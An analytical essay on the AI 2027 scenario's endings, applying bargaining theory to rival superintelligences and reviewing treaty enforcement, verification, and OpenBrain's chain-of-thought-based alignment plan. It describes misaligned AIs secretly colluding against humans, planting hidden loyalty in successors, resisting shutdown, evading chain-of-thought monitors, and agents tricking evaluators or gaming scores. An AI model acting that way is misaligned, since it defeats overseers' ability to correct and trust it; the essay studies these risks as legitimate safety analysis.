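A stronger AI would make concessions to a weaker one because a deal leaves it with more than it could expect from a war. The better its chances of winning, the less it has to concede. If the American AI were certain to win but would still lose 0.1 in the war, it would concede at most 0.1. If it were certain to win without losses, it would concede nothing and take over, which would also leave a single AI in control. In AI 2027 the two AIs bargain because the American side never gets that far ahead.

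The range gets wider when the two sides want different things. Suppose the American side cares equally about Earth and space, while DeepCent-2 cares only about space. With the same odds and losses as before, a war is still worth 0.7 to the American side and 0.1 to DeepCent-2, where 1 is the value each side places on having everything. Keeping all of Earth gives the American side 0.5, so it needs only 40% of space to match what it expects from a war. DeepCent-2 needs only 10% of space to do the same, so the American share of space can be anything from 40% to 90%.

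The slowdown ending works roughly this way, with DeepCent-2 trading influence on Earth for a few extra percent of space. In the race ending, the two AIs' goals are more alike, so they gain less from trading. But they have another reason to avoid a fight, because a fight could give people a chance to notice the plot and shut both down.

Fearon's result depends on the two sides being able to divide the prize, which side-payments usually make possible. Resources in space are easy to divide. Supreme authority on Earth is harder to divide, much like the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Consensus-1 avoids this problem because neither AI gets the highest position.

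The result also requires that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same expected size. Fearon compares a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler. An AI that valued only total control would prefer the gamble, because a guaranteed 20% of the universe would be worth nothing to it. Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed, which makes it a good candidate for a bargain. AI 2027 gives less detail about DeepCent-2's attitude to risk.

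The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which AI 2027's China is not. Scholars have often blamed wars on leaders who benefit from them while their soldiers and citizens suffer. In the slowdown ending, a similar split makes peace easier, because DeepCent-2 gains from the deal while China's government bears the loss. DeepCent-2 can therefore accept terms that Beijing would have fought to prevent.

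### Why rivals go to war anyway

If a better settlement always exists, something has to stop the two sides from reaching it. Fearon finds two convincing explanations. One is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. The other is that neither can commit to keeping a deal.

Private information can prevent a deal by making the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the American AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, while the Chinese AI puts the American chance at only 0.6. If war would lose each side 0.1 of what is at stake, the American AI won't accept a share below 0.8 and the Chinese AI won't concede more than 0.7. The bargaining range disappears whenever their estimates differ by more than their combined losses from war, which are 0.2 in this example.

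They could try to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Fearon proves that in a simple version of this situation, where one side makes a final demand and the other can speak first, nothing the other side says changes the demand or the risk of war. Telling the truth can also hurt a side's chances of winning. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

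An AI with hidden access to its rival's datacentres would have the same problem. It could prove its strength by revealing the access, but the rival would then cut it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the split of space as coming from something like a calculation, which only works if both AIs accept similar estimates of each other's strength. I don't see a strong reason to expect that superhuman espionage would bring those estimates together more than superhuman secrecy would push them apart, or the reverse, though either might happen.

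Commitment is the harder problem, because it remains even when both sides know everything. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate because a cheat can expect punishment later, but a dead gunslinger can't punish anyone, and neither can an AI that its rival has permanently deleted.

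Weapons that reward a surprise attack make this worse. Suppose the American side would win with probability 0.9 if it struck first but only 0.6 if China did. It would want at least 0.8 of the prize in return for not attacking, while China would rather attack than let the American side have more than 0.7. The race ending includes some weapons of this kind, such as small drones that spies could smuggle into a country and launch in swarms at datacentres and bases from a few kilometres away. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself, but it leaves less room for agreement and so makes other disputes more dangerous.

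Shifts in power create a similar temptation. Suppose the American side would win with probability 0.6 today and 0.8 next year. China can expect 0.3 from fighting now. If it waits a year, the Americans will be strong enough to demand 0.9, leaving China with 0.1. They can promise to be more generous, but nothing would force them to keep that promise once they are stronger.

Concessions today don't solve this either. If this year accounts for a tenth of the prize's total value and the Americans let China have all of it, China gets 0.1 this year plus a tenth of the remaining 0.9. The total is 0.19, still less than 0.3, so China attacks. The problem is worse in AI 2027 because nearly all the value lies in a distant future in space, and whatever China gets this year is almost nothing by comparison.

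China is roughly in this position in 2028, as the American lead grows. An enforceable promise would solve the problem. If something could guarantee China 0.35 of the prize forever, China would prefer that to the 0.3 it could expect from fighting, and the Americans would prefer 0.65 to the 0.5 they could expect from an immediate war. A rising power can therefore benefit from making a promise it can't break. Consensus-1 is supposed to enforce that promise, like the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack.

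### Building an AI that obeys a treaty

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how a deal could bind both AIs in an appendix on coordination technology. The two sides jointly design a successor that either pursues a compromise between their interests, as in the race ending, or always obeys a treaty, as in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is impossible today but would be easy once somebody has solved the technical problem of aligning superintelligences, because anyone who can align an AI to a Spec can also align one to a treaty.

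Training an AI to follow a treaty is comparable to training one to follow a Spec, and might even be easier, since a treaty covers fewer situations. But only OpenBrain has to be convinced that its AI follows the Spec, whereas a treaty's AI has to be trusted by two rivals who each expect the other to cheat. Neither may be reassured by a method the other invented. Winning that trust could be difficult, since even OpenBrain's own alignment team can't be sure that Safer-4 is aligned.

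Each side also has to know how to align a superintelligence. Agent-4 seems to have worked this out in the race ending, as does OpenBrain with its Safer models in the slowdown ending. It is less clear that DeepCent-2 has. If only the American AI knows how, the Chinese AI has to rely on its rival's methods to build the joint successor that would arbitrate between them. Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 could easily align its own successor, and would presumably be more doubtful about a joint one, which has to hold two sets of goals.

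### Could either side back out halfway?

Consensus-1 would be useless, however well designed, until it controlled enough hardware, so the two countries replace their old chips with new ones a few at a time. AI 2027 argues that this removes the need for trust. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure as well as the 30% of its own that already runs treaty-compliant AIs.

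Suppose computing power stands in for military force. After the merger of American companies, OpenBrain has about 50% of the world's AI computing power and China has about 10%, which we can count as 50 units and 10 units. Let *r* be the share of its chips that each side has replaced with treaty-bound ones. If the United States defects, it keeps 50(1 − *r*) units and faces 50*r* + 10 units, made up of its own treaty-bound chips and all of China's. The two are equal when *r* is 0.4, so the United States would be outmatched only if more than 40% of the chips had been replaced.

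| Share of chips replaced | If the US defects: its force against the rest | If China defects: its force against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 10 | 10 against 50 |
| 20% | 40 against 20 | 8 against 52 |
| 30% | 35 against 25 | 7 against 53 |
| 40% | 30 against 30 | 6 against 54 |
| 60% | 20 against 40 | 4 against 56 |
| 100% | 0 against 60 | 0 against 60 |

China is outmatched from the start, but the United States is outmatched only once it has replaced more than 40% of its chips. At 30%, the stage in the appendix's example, an American defector would still have 35 units against 25. Starting a civil war would be dangerous, but the balance of force alone wouldn't prevent it. In the slowdown ending, the new chips are still only a significant minority of the total in October 2028, three months after the deal, so the United States might still have been able to back out then.

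If the stronger side has *S* units and the weaker side has *W*, the turning point is ½(1 − *W*/*S*). This is zero when the sides are equal and never reaches one half, so replacing half of the stronger side's chips would always be enough in this model.

The calculation treats computing power as military force, which also depends on robots, missiles and factories. It also leaves out that a defector could cut the electricity to a building full of treaty-bound chips before they could do anything. But the two countries can replace their most important chips first, as a note to the slowdown ending suggests. If the first 20% of American chips replaced were running 40% of American forces, the turning point would come at 20%. The figures of 50 and 10 are also from late 2027, and both countries have built more by the following summer.

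A better argument for the gradual swap than the one in the appendix is that each replacement leaves both sides slightly worse placed to defect. The United States can already defect on the first day, when it has 50 units against 10. If both sides preferred the deal to a war when they signed it, neither has more reason to break it later, at least until something outside the model changes.

Fearon's work supports taking small steps. A concession is dangerous when it makes the other side much stronger, because that side can then demand more. In a footnote, he reports that this danger leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning. Finland refused to give up a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Datacentres can swap chips in small batches, so neither country has to give up a large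 advantage at once.

In this model, it hardly matters whether the two countries replace their chips at the same pace, because China's protection depends only on the share of American chips replaced. Pace matters more if either side suspects a hidden flaw in Consensus-1, since the country that replaced its chips first would suffer first.

Either country could also hide some old chips. In the slowdown ending, the AIs accept that they can't find them all. Once most of a country's chips run the new AIs, those AIs have a duty to track down its secret datacentres. That makes cheating very risky, if Consensus-1 is what both sides think it is.

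### Could one AI corrupt the new one?

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 both have good reason to tamper with the design of Consensus-1. Each might try to make it secretly loyal to itself, as Agent-4 did with Agent-5. It is unclear what either would lose by trying. If the other AI caught the attempt before any chips had been handed over, it would have little choice but to remove the flaw and continue, since both would still prefer a deal to a war.

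Joint design helps because each AI can check the other's contributions, and it helps most when the two are about equally capable. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 is well behind Agent-5, so it might be unable to see a flaw that Agent-5 built in, just as most of OpenBrain couldn't see Agent-4's plans.

The weaker AI could refuse any design it didn't fully understand. OpenBrain does something similar in the slowdown ending. Safer-3 is more capable than Safer-2, and humans can't follow its thinking, but OpenBrain builds it so that Safer-2 can. A version of Consensus-1 that DeepCent-2 could read would probably be less capable than one Agent-5 could build alone. Agent-5 might accept that, since an enforcer only has to be stronger than a party that cheats.

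Tampering with Consensus-1 would probably not keep two AIs in power. If Agent-5 secretly made Consensus-1 loyal to itself, there would still be only one AI in control, and DeepCent-2 would have lost its share. It would be worse if each side hid a flaw in Consensus-1. Whichever AI used its flaw first could seize the enforcer, so both would have a reason to move early, and their struggle to control it could start the fight that the deal was supposed to prevent.

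### The danger of committing too early

An AI might also ruin the negotiations before they start by rushing to commit to a threat. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that judge each choice only by its expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because giving in then has the best consequences, so its rival gains by committing to a threat first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

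Suppose the American AI has programmed itself never to accept less than 0.85 of the prize, and the Chinese AI never to accept less than 0.2. Each demand lies within the bargaining range of the earlier example, but together they add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole prize. The AIs would then go to war, even though any split giving the American AI between 0.7 and 0.9 would be better for both.

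This could happen even if neither AI is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early to resist and punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair split, but they sometimes produce different splits. Years later the AIs meet and find that their commitments require them to fight each other.

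More intelligence doesn't automatically solve the problem, because agents have an incentive to commit before thinking for long. An AI might therefore lock in a rule early in its development and still be bound by it as a superintelligence. Being first depends on which agent learns about the other's commitment while it can still adjust its own, not just on which commits earlier.

In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sensible agent wouldn't reward early threats. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair, so it agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, which removes the incentive to make it. But both players still get nothing about one time in six, and that is a very large risk to accept when the alternative to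 a deal is a war between superintelligences.

Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well. He was less confident about the AIs people build, since they might pick up cruder habits early in training. A waiting period could help. Each AI would announce its commitments but could withdraw them until it had seen the other's.

In AI 2027 the two AIs reach agreement quickly, perhaps because neither made the mistake of binding itself beforehand. That is plausible for AIs that both value patience. But both had to avoid this mistake, even though they came from different countries and one was the product of a rushed and failed attempt at alignment.

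### AIs that can read each other's code

It is sometimes possible to prove what a computer program will do, which can't be done for a person. A small field of mathematics studies what happens when programs have access to each other's code before they act.

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which a player who defects gains 1 unit and the other loses 2. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

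In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. One such program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

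Requiring an exact copy is a serious weakness, because two programs that behave identically will still defect against each other if one line of their code differs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing code, so that programs that act the same get the same treatment. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) use mathematical proof. They can cooperate with programs that look quite different from them, but never with one that defects.

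One later program of this type searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't find one below a set length. Two copies of it both find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, which is surprising because each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. The 2016 paper is part of this work on programs with limited computing power, a limit any real AI would also have.

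These results suggest that two superintelligences might solve Fearon's commitment problem without an outside enforcer. But China refuses to let the Americans examine DeepCent-2's weights, and an AI can't prove much about a rival whose weights it can't read. Proving how a huge neural network will behave is also far harder than proving how a few lines of code will. Even if the proof succeeded, the rival might run a different system from the one it had shown.

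Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor, avoids some of the difficulties of having two AIs inspect each other. Neither side has to reveal its existing AI, because both can inspect the new one from the beginning, and the special chips are meant to ensure that each country actually runs it.

Partial knowledge of each other may also help two AIs cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive only some information about their opponents. With more information, the programs could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation also emerged when more successful programs spread. These were formal programs in a simple game rather than trained AIs, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

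Duclaux and colleagues see such cooperation mainly as a danger, because many safety methods rely on AIs to report each other. They cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Their behavior resembles the collusion in the race ending, but the 2026 agents came from one company, and rival AIs might find it harder to cooperate.

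Reading each other's code also doesn't settle the terms of a deal. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee on its own. These stable outcomes include mutual defection and very unequal deals. In the earlier example, transparency could help the AIs keep to any split between 0.7 and 0.9, but they would still have to choose one.

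### Treaties between governments

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "unification by treaty", Bostrom asks whether several powers that remained after the arrival of superhuman AI might join together by agreement. An AI that could satisfy its goals with limited resources would find a guaranteed share especially attractive. But the powers would have to agree on terms and make sure nobody cheated, and inspectors might steal secrets or miss hidden weapons.

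The two endings of AI 2027 reach Bostrom's result for a narrower reason. Both AIs want almost unlimited resources, so a modest share wouldn't satisfy them, but they compromise because war would be destructive. Consensus-1 replaces the inspectors and enforces the deal, and neither party can dismiss it. The human governments never solve the problem of cheating in their own talks.

In an appendix on verification, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe four kinds of check. One uses spies, hackers and satellites to look for large training runs, though a government might hide one on a secret server. Another gives officials AI lie detector tests, if anyone can build a reliable detector, but politicians would have little desire to see it widely used.

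A third option is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is the easiest arrangement to verify and the most expensive. Both sides would expect the other to hide a few clusters. A hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power would do research only about 5% as fast, but that would be the fastest in the world with everything else switched off. Over time the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling and spying.

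The appendix's last option keeps the chips running but adds a device to each one that reports what the chip is doing. Each chip and its device sit in a secure box that checks whether the chip is following the agreed policy, an approach known as FlexHEG. Hidden clusters would matter less because they would have to compete with large monitored datacentres that are still doing research. In the scenario, the AIs think it could work if each country let the other help design the devices and supervise their installation, with regular inspections for tampering.

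As of 2026, chips with these protections aren't ready to stop a determined government. Choussat and Khoja (2026) accept in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that tools for verifying a chip's work without exposing secrets are not yet robust. A state could physically extract the device's secret keys or use lasers to flip individual bits of data. Many sceptics conclude that a deal with China would have to wait for years of research.

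Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think governments don't need the new chips. Under their plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would each send human inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, code and records of how the company used its computing power, but couldn't change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own use.

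The inspectors could check whether the jobs that used the most computing power were part of research into more capable AI. They could limit how long AIs worked unsupervised and stop the AIs from starting training runs. To find undeclared projects, the two governments would compare the chips in known datacentres with manufacturers' sales records, then check satellite images and electricity use.

Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that neither country would let its rival read everything by arguing that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs and publish research, spies can bribe or threaten insiders, and hackers can get in through software and hardware suppliers. Choussat and Khoja also note that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

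The case for the plan is strongest for the period before AIs take over the research. People could plausibly follow what a company was doing then, and they could enforce a ban on letting AIs design their own successors. Once AIs did all the research, inspectors would be reading records that a hostile AI could have written, and the companies' own AIs, which the plan would use to search for violations, might themselves be hostile. The plan could prevent the need for Consensus-1, but it probably couldn't replace Consensus-1 once that need arose.

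Hidden chips are another weak point. Choussat and Khoja say producers couldn't easily conceal their output. But in AI 2027, China relies partly on smuggled chips and on less advanced ones it makes itself. Sales records from the leading manufacturers would show how many smuggled chips existed but not where they had gone. Finding a missing 1% of the world's chips would also be much harder than finding a missing 10%.

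Political interest in such a deal has grown. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The request is only to develop these methods, and no inspector from either country has yet had to show that whole-lab inspection works.

The type of enforcement also affects how many powers remain. A government that has admitted inspectors can expel them. Choussat and Khoja plan for that case and suggest that the other country could respond with export controls or sabotage. Such an agreement would leave two powers that could still defy each other. Once Consensus-1 runs most of the chips, neither signatory has a comparable way out. That makes its treaty the best solution to the commitment problem, but it also ends both signatories' independence.

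## Does alignment decide how many powers remain, or only which one?

A single power remains in both endings of AI 2027, although the American AI is misaligned in one and aligned in the other. This seems to support the view that alignment would decide only who benefits, since an AI that enforces an unbreakable treaty ends the independence of both sides, whoever its designers were loyal to. However, the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, so they cover only two of the four possible combinations of aligned and misaligned AIs.

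In the table, a loyal AI is one aligned to the people who built it, so a loyal Chinese AI serves Beijing. AI 2027 doesn't include the two cases in which the Chinese AI is loyal. The outcomes suggested for them are inferences from the scenario's premises, and Kokotajlo and colleagues might disagree.

| | Chinese AI loyal | Chinese AI misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| American AI loyal | Unwritten. The governments make a deal and both probably survive, either under one enforcer or as two powers | Slowdown ending. The United States leads the world, and Consensus-1 enforces the treaty |
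| American AI misaligned | Unwritten. China might keep Earth while the American AI gets most of space, unless that AI is strong enough to take everything | Race ending. Consensus-1 replaces both AIs and kills almost everyone |

### If both AIs are loyal

A loyal DeepCent-2 would report every American offer to Beijing instead of bargaining in secret, so the treaty both governments signed would be the real agreement and not a decoy.

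China's government would also be harder to overthrow. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 lets the government fall in exchange for a few extra percent of space because it places no value on the government's survival. Suppose China's leaders instead put half the total value of a settlement on staying in power and half on resources in space. Staying in power with 10% of space would then be worth 0.55 of that total to them. Losing power and getting all of space would be worth only 0.5, so no share of space could persuade them to step down. The United States could threaten them instead, but leaders who expect to lose power either way have little reason not to fight, and China's leaders have nuclear weapons.

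Both governments would therefore probably survive a deal. Whether they still counted as two powers would depend on how they enforced it. Inspectors would leave both governments free to withdraw, while Consensus-1 would create a singleton, though one that protected them both. China has more reason to want Consensus-1 because it is falling behind. A loyal DeepCent-2 might well recommend it, after explaining to Beijing what China would give up.

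Loyal AIs could also make war more likely. The American President chooses to race in February 2028, and a loyal DeepCent-2 would help Beijing resist him. In the race ending, the two AIs avoid a fight partly because it might expose their plot, a reason loyal AIs would not have. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 betrays Beijing, which gives Washington most of what it could have won in a war. If DeepCent-2 were loyal, the dispute between the governments would remain. If the United States won a war over it, only one power would remain, even without a treaty.

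### If only the Chinese AI is loyal

The slowdown ending's bargain could then favour China. Agent-5 doesn't care about the United States, and nearly all the resources it wants are in space. It might let DeepCent-2 do what it likes on Earth, including installing a pro-Beijing government in Washington, in return for a larger share of space.

Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining example, that Agent-5 had an 80% chance of winning a war that would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If it placed no value on Earth, it would accept any deal that gave it at least 70% of space. China could keep all of Earth and up to 30% of space, despite being much weaker.

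Even with a loyal AI, China would be in a worse position in the race ending than America is in the slowdown ending, where the loyal AI is also the stronger one. In the race ending, Agent-5 is well ahead of DeepCent-2 in 2028 and has much more computing power. If Agent-5 became certain to win with almost no losses, it would have no reason to share anything, and both China and its loyal AI would be defeated.

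China also seems unlikely to get a loyal AI first. In January 2028, DeepCent has less expertise in aligning advanced AI than OpenBrain had in August 2027, so it would need luck for the quick alignment method it picks to work.

### How China's misaligned AI helps the United States

The American victory in the slowdown ending requires a loyal AI in the United States and a disloyal one in China. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal, China's government would have had a superhuman negotiator working for its survival and probably wouldn't have fallen in 2030.

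Alignment therefore affects who wins, whether the losing government survives and, if both AIs are misaligned, whether more than a few people survive. It has less effect on how many powers remain. Any of the four cases can end with one power, if the two sides build an enforcer that neither can escape or if one of them wins a war. Two powers would last only if both sides refused such an enforcer and neither could defeat the other. This outcome is more likely when both AIs are loyal, because governments value their own independence and a misaligned AI may not.

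A country with an aligned AI therefore has an incentive to keep its alignment method from its rivals. Sharing OpenBrain's method could protect Chinese people from their own country's AI, but it would also remove the weakness that lets the United States win without a war. American diplomats warn Beijing about DeepCent-2 in June 2028, before DeepCent-2 offers to betray the Chinese government, but AI 2027 doesn't show them offering China the method.

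### How OpenBrain aligns its AI

Language models of 2025 solved hard problems by writing out their steps in a chain of thought, which people could read. Agent-4 also thinks in what the scenario calls neuralese, long lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. Neuralese makes a model more capable and could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token (a word or part of a word), but people can't read it.

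For Safer-1, OpenBrain returns to Agent-2's basic training and removes the neuralese, so the model has to think in English. The company doesn't reward thoughts for looking nice, because that could teach the model to write nicer thoughts without giving it better goals. Another system rewords the text to make it harder to hide messages there. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

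Safer-1 is otherwise trained much like Agent-4, so it still acquires the wrong goals, but researchers can now see what those goals are. They change the training, read the new model's thoughts, compare them with the Spec and try again. After many misaligned models, they produce Safer-2, whose training rewards having the right goals rather than appearing to have them.

An appendix to AI 2027 lists some techniques this training might use. OpenBrain could limit what a model knows about its situation during parts of training, which would make it harder for the model to fake good behaviour. It could have AIs debate each other, or deliberately build misaligned models to study. It might also use 40% of its computing power for alignment training instead of 1%. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding, while people read the reports and argue about what to do next.

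A training method can also pass inspection by producing a model whose thoughts only look right. Suppose 5% of the methods OpenBrain tries produce an aligned model and another 2% produce a misaligned one that passes. About 71% of the methods that pass then produce an aligned model. Trying more methods would help OpenBrain find a passing one sooner, but wouldn't improve those odds. To improve them, OpenBrain would need a better inspection, or a second one that fails in different cases.

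Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and OpenBrain relies on Safer-2 to read Safer-3's thoughts. The plan then repeats, with each model checking its more capable successor.

Errors could build up along this chain. If each new model had a 5% chance of being misaligned without its predecessor noticing, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such failure in ten models. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each model, the total would stay below 10% for a chain of any length. The risk might fall as AIs become better inspectors, but the models they inspect would also be more capable.

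Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. But they think the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

### Readable reasoning in 2026

The plan depends on powerful AIs continuing to think in text that people can read. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a forum post about the plan, doubts that they will. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw monitoring this reasoning as a promising safety tool, though it misses some misbehaviour and the reasoning might not stay readable.

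In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This early evidence was reassuring because a model without that control should find it harder to keep a plan out of the text.

By September the evidence was less comforting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly in tests where it was told to try. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

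According to the same overview, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. But OpenAI's monitors also see what the model does, so the improvement may well be real. OpenBrain would face the same difficulty when judging Safer-2 by its thoughts.

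In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives three reasons why the company can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And improved basic training has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. He hopes researchers can reverse some of this, partly by training monitors that look directly inside the network. For now, he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

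Models' growing ability to think without writing is a particular problem for OpenBrain's plan. Removing neuralese makes a model write down only the thoughts it can't work out otherwise, and a more capable model can work out more without writing. OpenBrain reduces this problem by building Safer-1 on the older Agent-2, but a company whose older models could already do a lot without writing would gain less from going back to one.

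Astra's design has caused concern too. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the network processes information several times before the model writes anything. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives other companies a strong reason to copy them. OpenAI researchers told critics that they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable.

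Astra doesn't seem to use the full neuralese of AI 2027. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis of its likely design, explains that the recurrence happens before each token, rather than from one token to the next. Astra can therefore do more hidden thinking at each step, but would still have to write text to reason at length.

Kahn reports that Kokotajlo told Pachocki other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a measure that could help. It estimates how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood wants companies to share how far their designs allow hidden reasoning.

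A standard for model design wouldn't address everything that makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Better basic training and some design changes made models more capable without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and training on text produced by other models could improve their control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though it calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at avoiding detection.

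Companies can also give up some efficiency to keep a model's reasoning readable. Earlier OpenAI research, according to Inc. Russia, found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. OpenBrain accepts a similar tradeoff when it replaces Agent-4 with the slower Safer-1. Real companies might not lose as much speed, but they would face the same temptation to let a rival slow down alone.

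### AIs as alignment researchers

OpenBrain also needs AIs to do most of its alignment research, because hundreds of top human researchers would take many years to do it alone. The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging on this point. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in groups of five. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate evaluator rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

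The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, since only they could revise their methods, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

A smaller experiment resembled OpenBrain's chain of models more closely. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models were also almost equal in ability, at 156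 and 158 on a general index, whereas Safer-2 has to check a much smarter successor.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the more general problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that a model checking another from the same family may share its blind spots. OpenBrain's Safer models all belong to one family.

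The ten failures were also ones that researchers already knew how to measure. Agent-4's most dangerous failing was a secret plan for its successor, and an agent can't improve its score on a failure that has no test. Chen and colleagues make the same point about new and rare failures. They add that some failures may appear only over days of work, which could slow alignment research relative to capabilities research. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks, the kind of training that gives Agent-4 its goals.

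A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agents retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models. Automated alignment research therefore relies partly on readable reasoning, which OpenAI expects to become less useful.

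Progress in this field could also help China. Anthropic has published the software behind its automated researchers so that others can use it to align their own models. Running one agent costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. If such tools improve and remain public, a company in DeepCent's position could do better than picking an untested method from hundreds of competing experts. The tools might only give Beijing more convincing test results for an AI that was still disloyal. If they worked, though, Beijing would have a loyal AI negotiating for it, and Washington could no longer bring down the Chinese government by offering that AI a few percent of space.

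## What happens when the premises are changed?

The AI Futures Project has changed AI 2027's premises twice. In January 2026 it published a scenario in which OpenBrain has two close American competitors and Agent-4 resists being shut down. This scenario still ends with Consensus-1 enforcing a treaty on everyone. In July it published a plan in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down before their AIs can make a deal for them. This plan leaves at least two powers in place for about a decade, though it may also end with a single highest authority.

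### Three close American companies

Steven Veld wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 11 January 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped him choose the events, consider them at least plausible.

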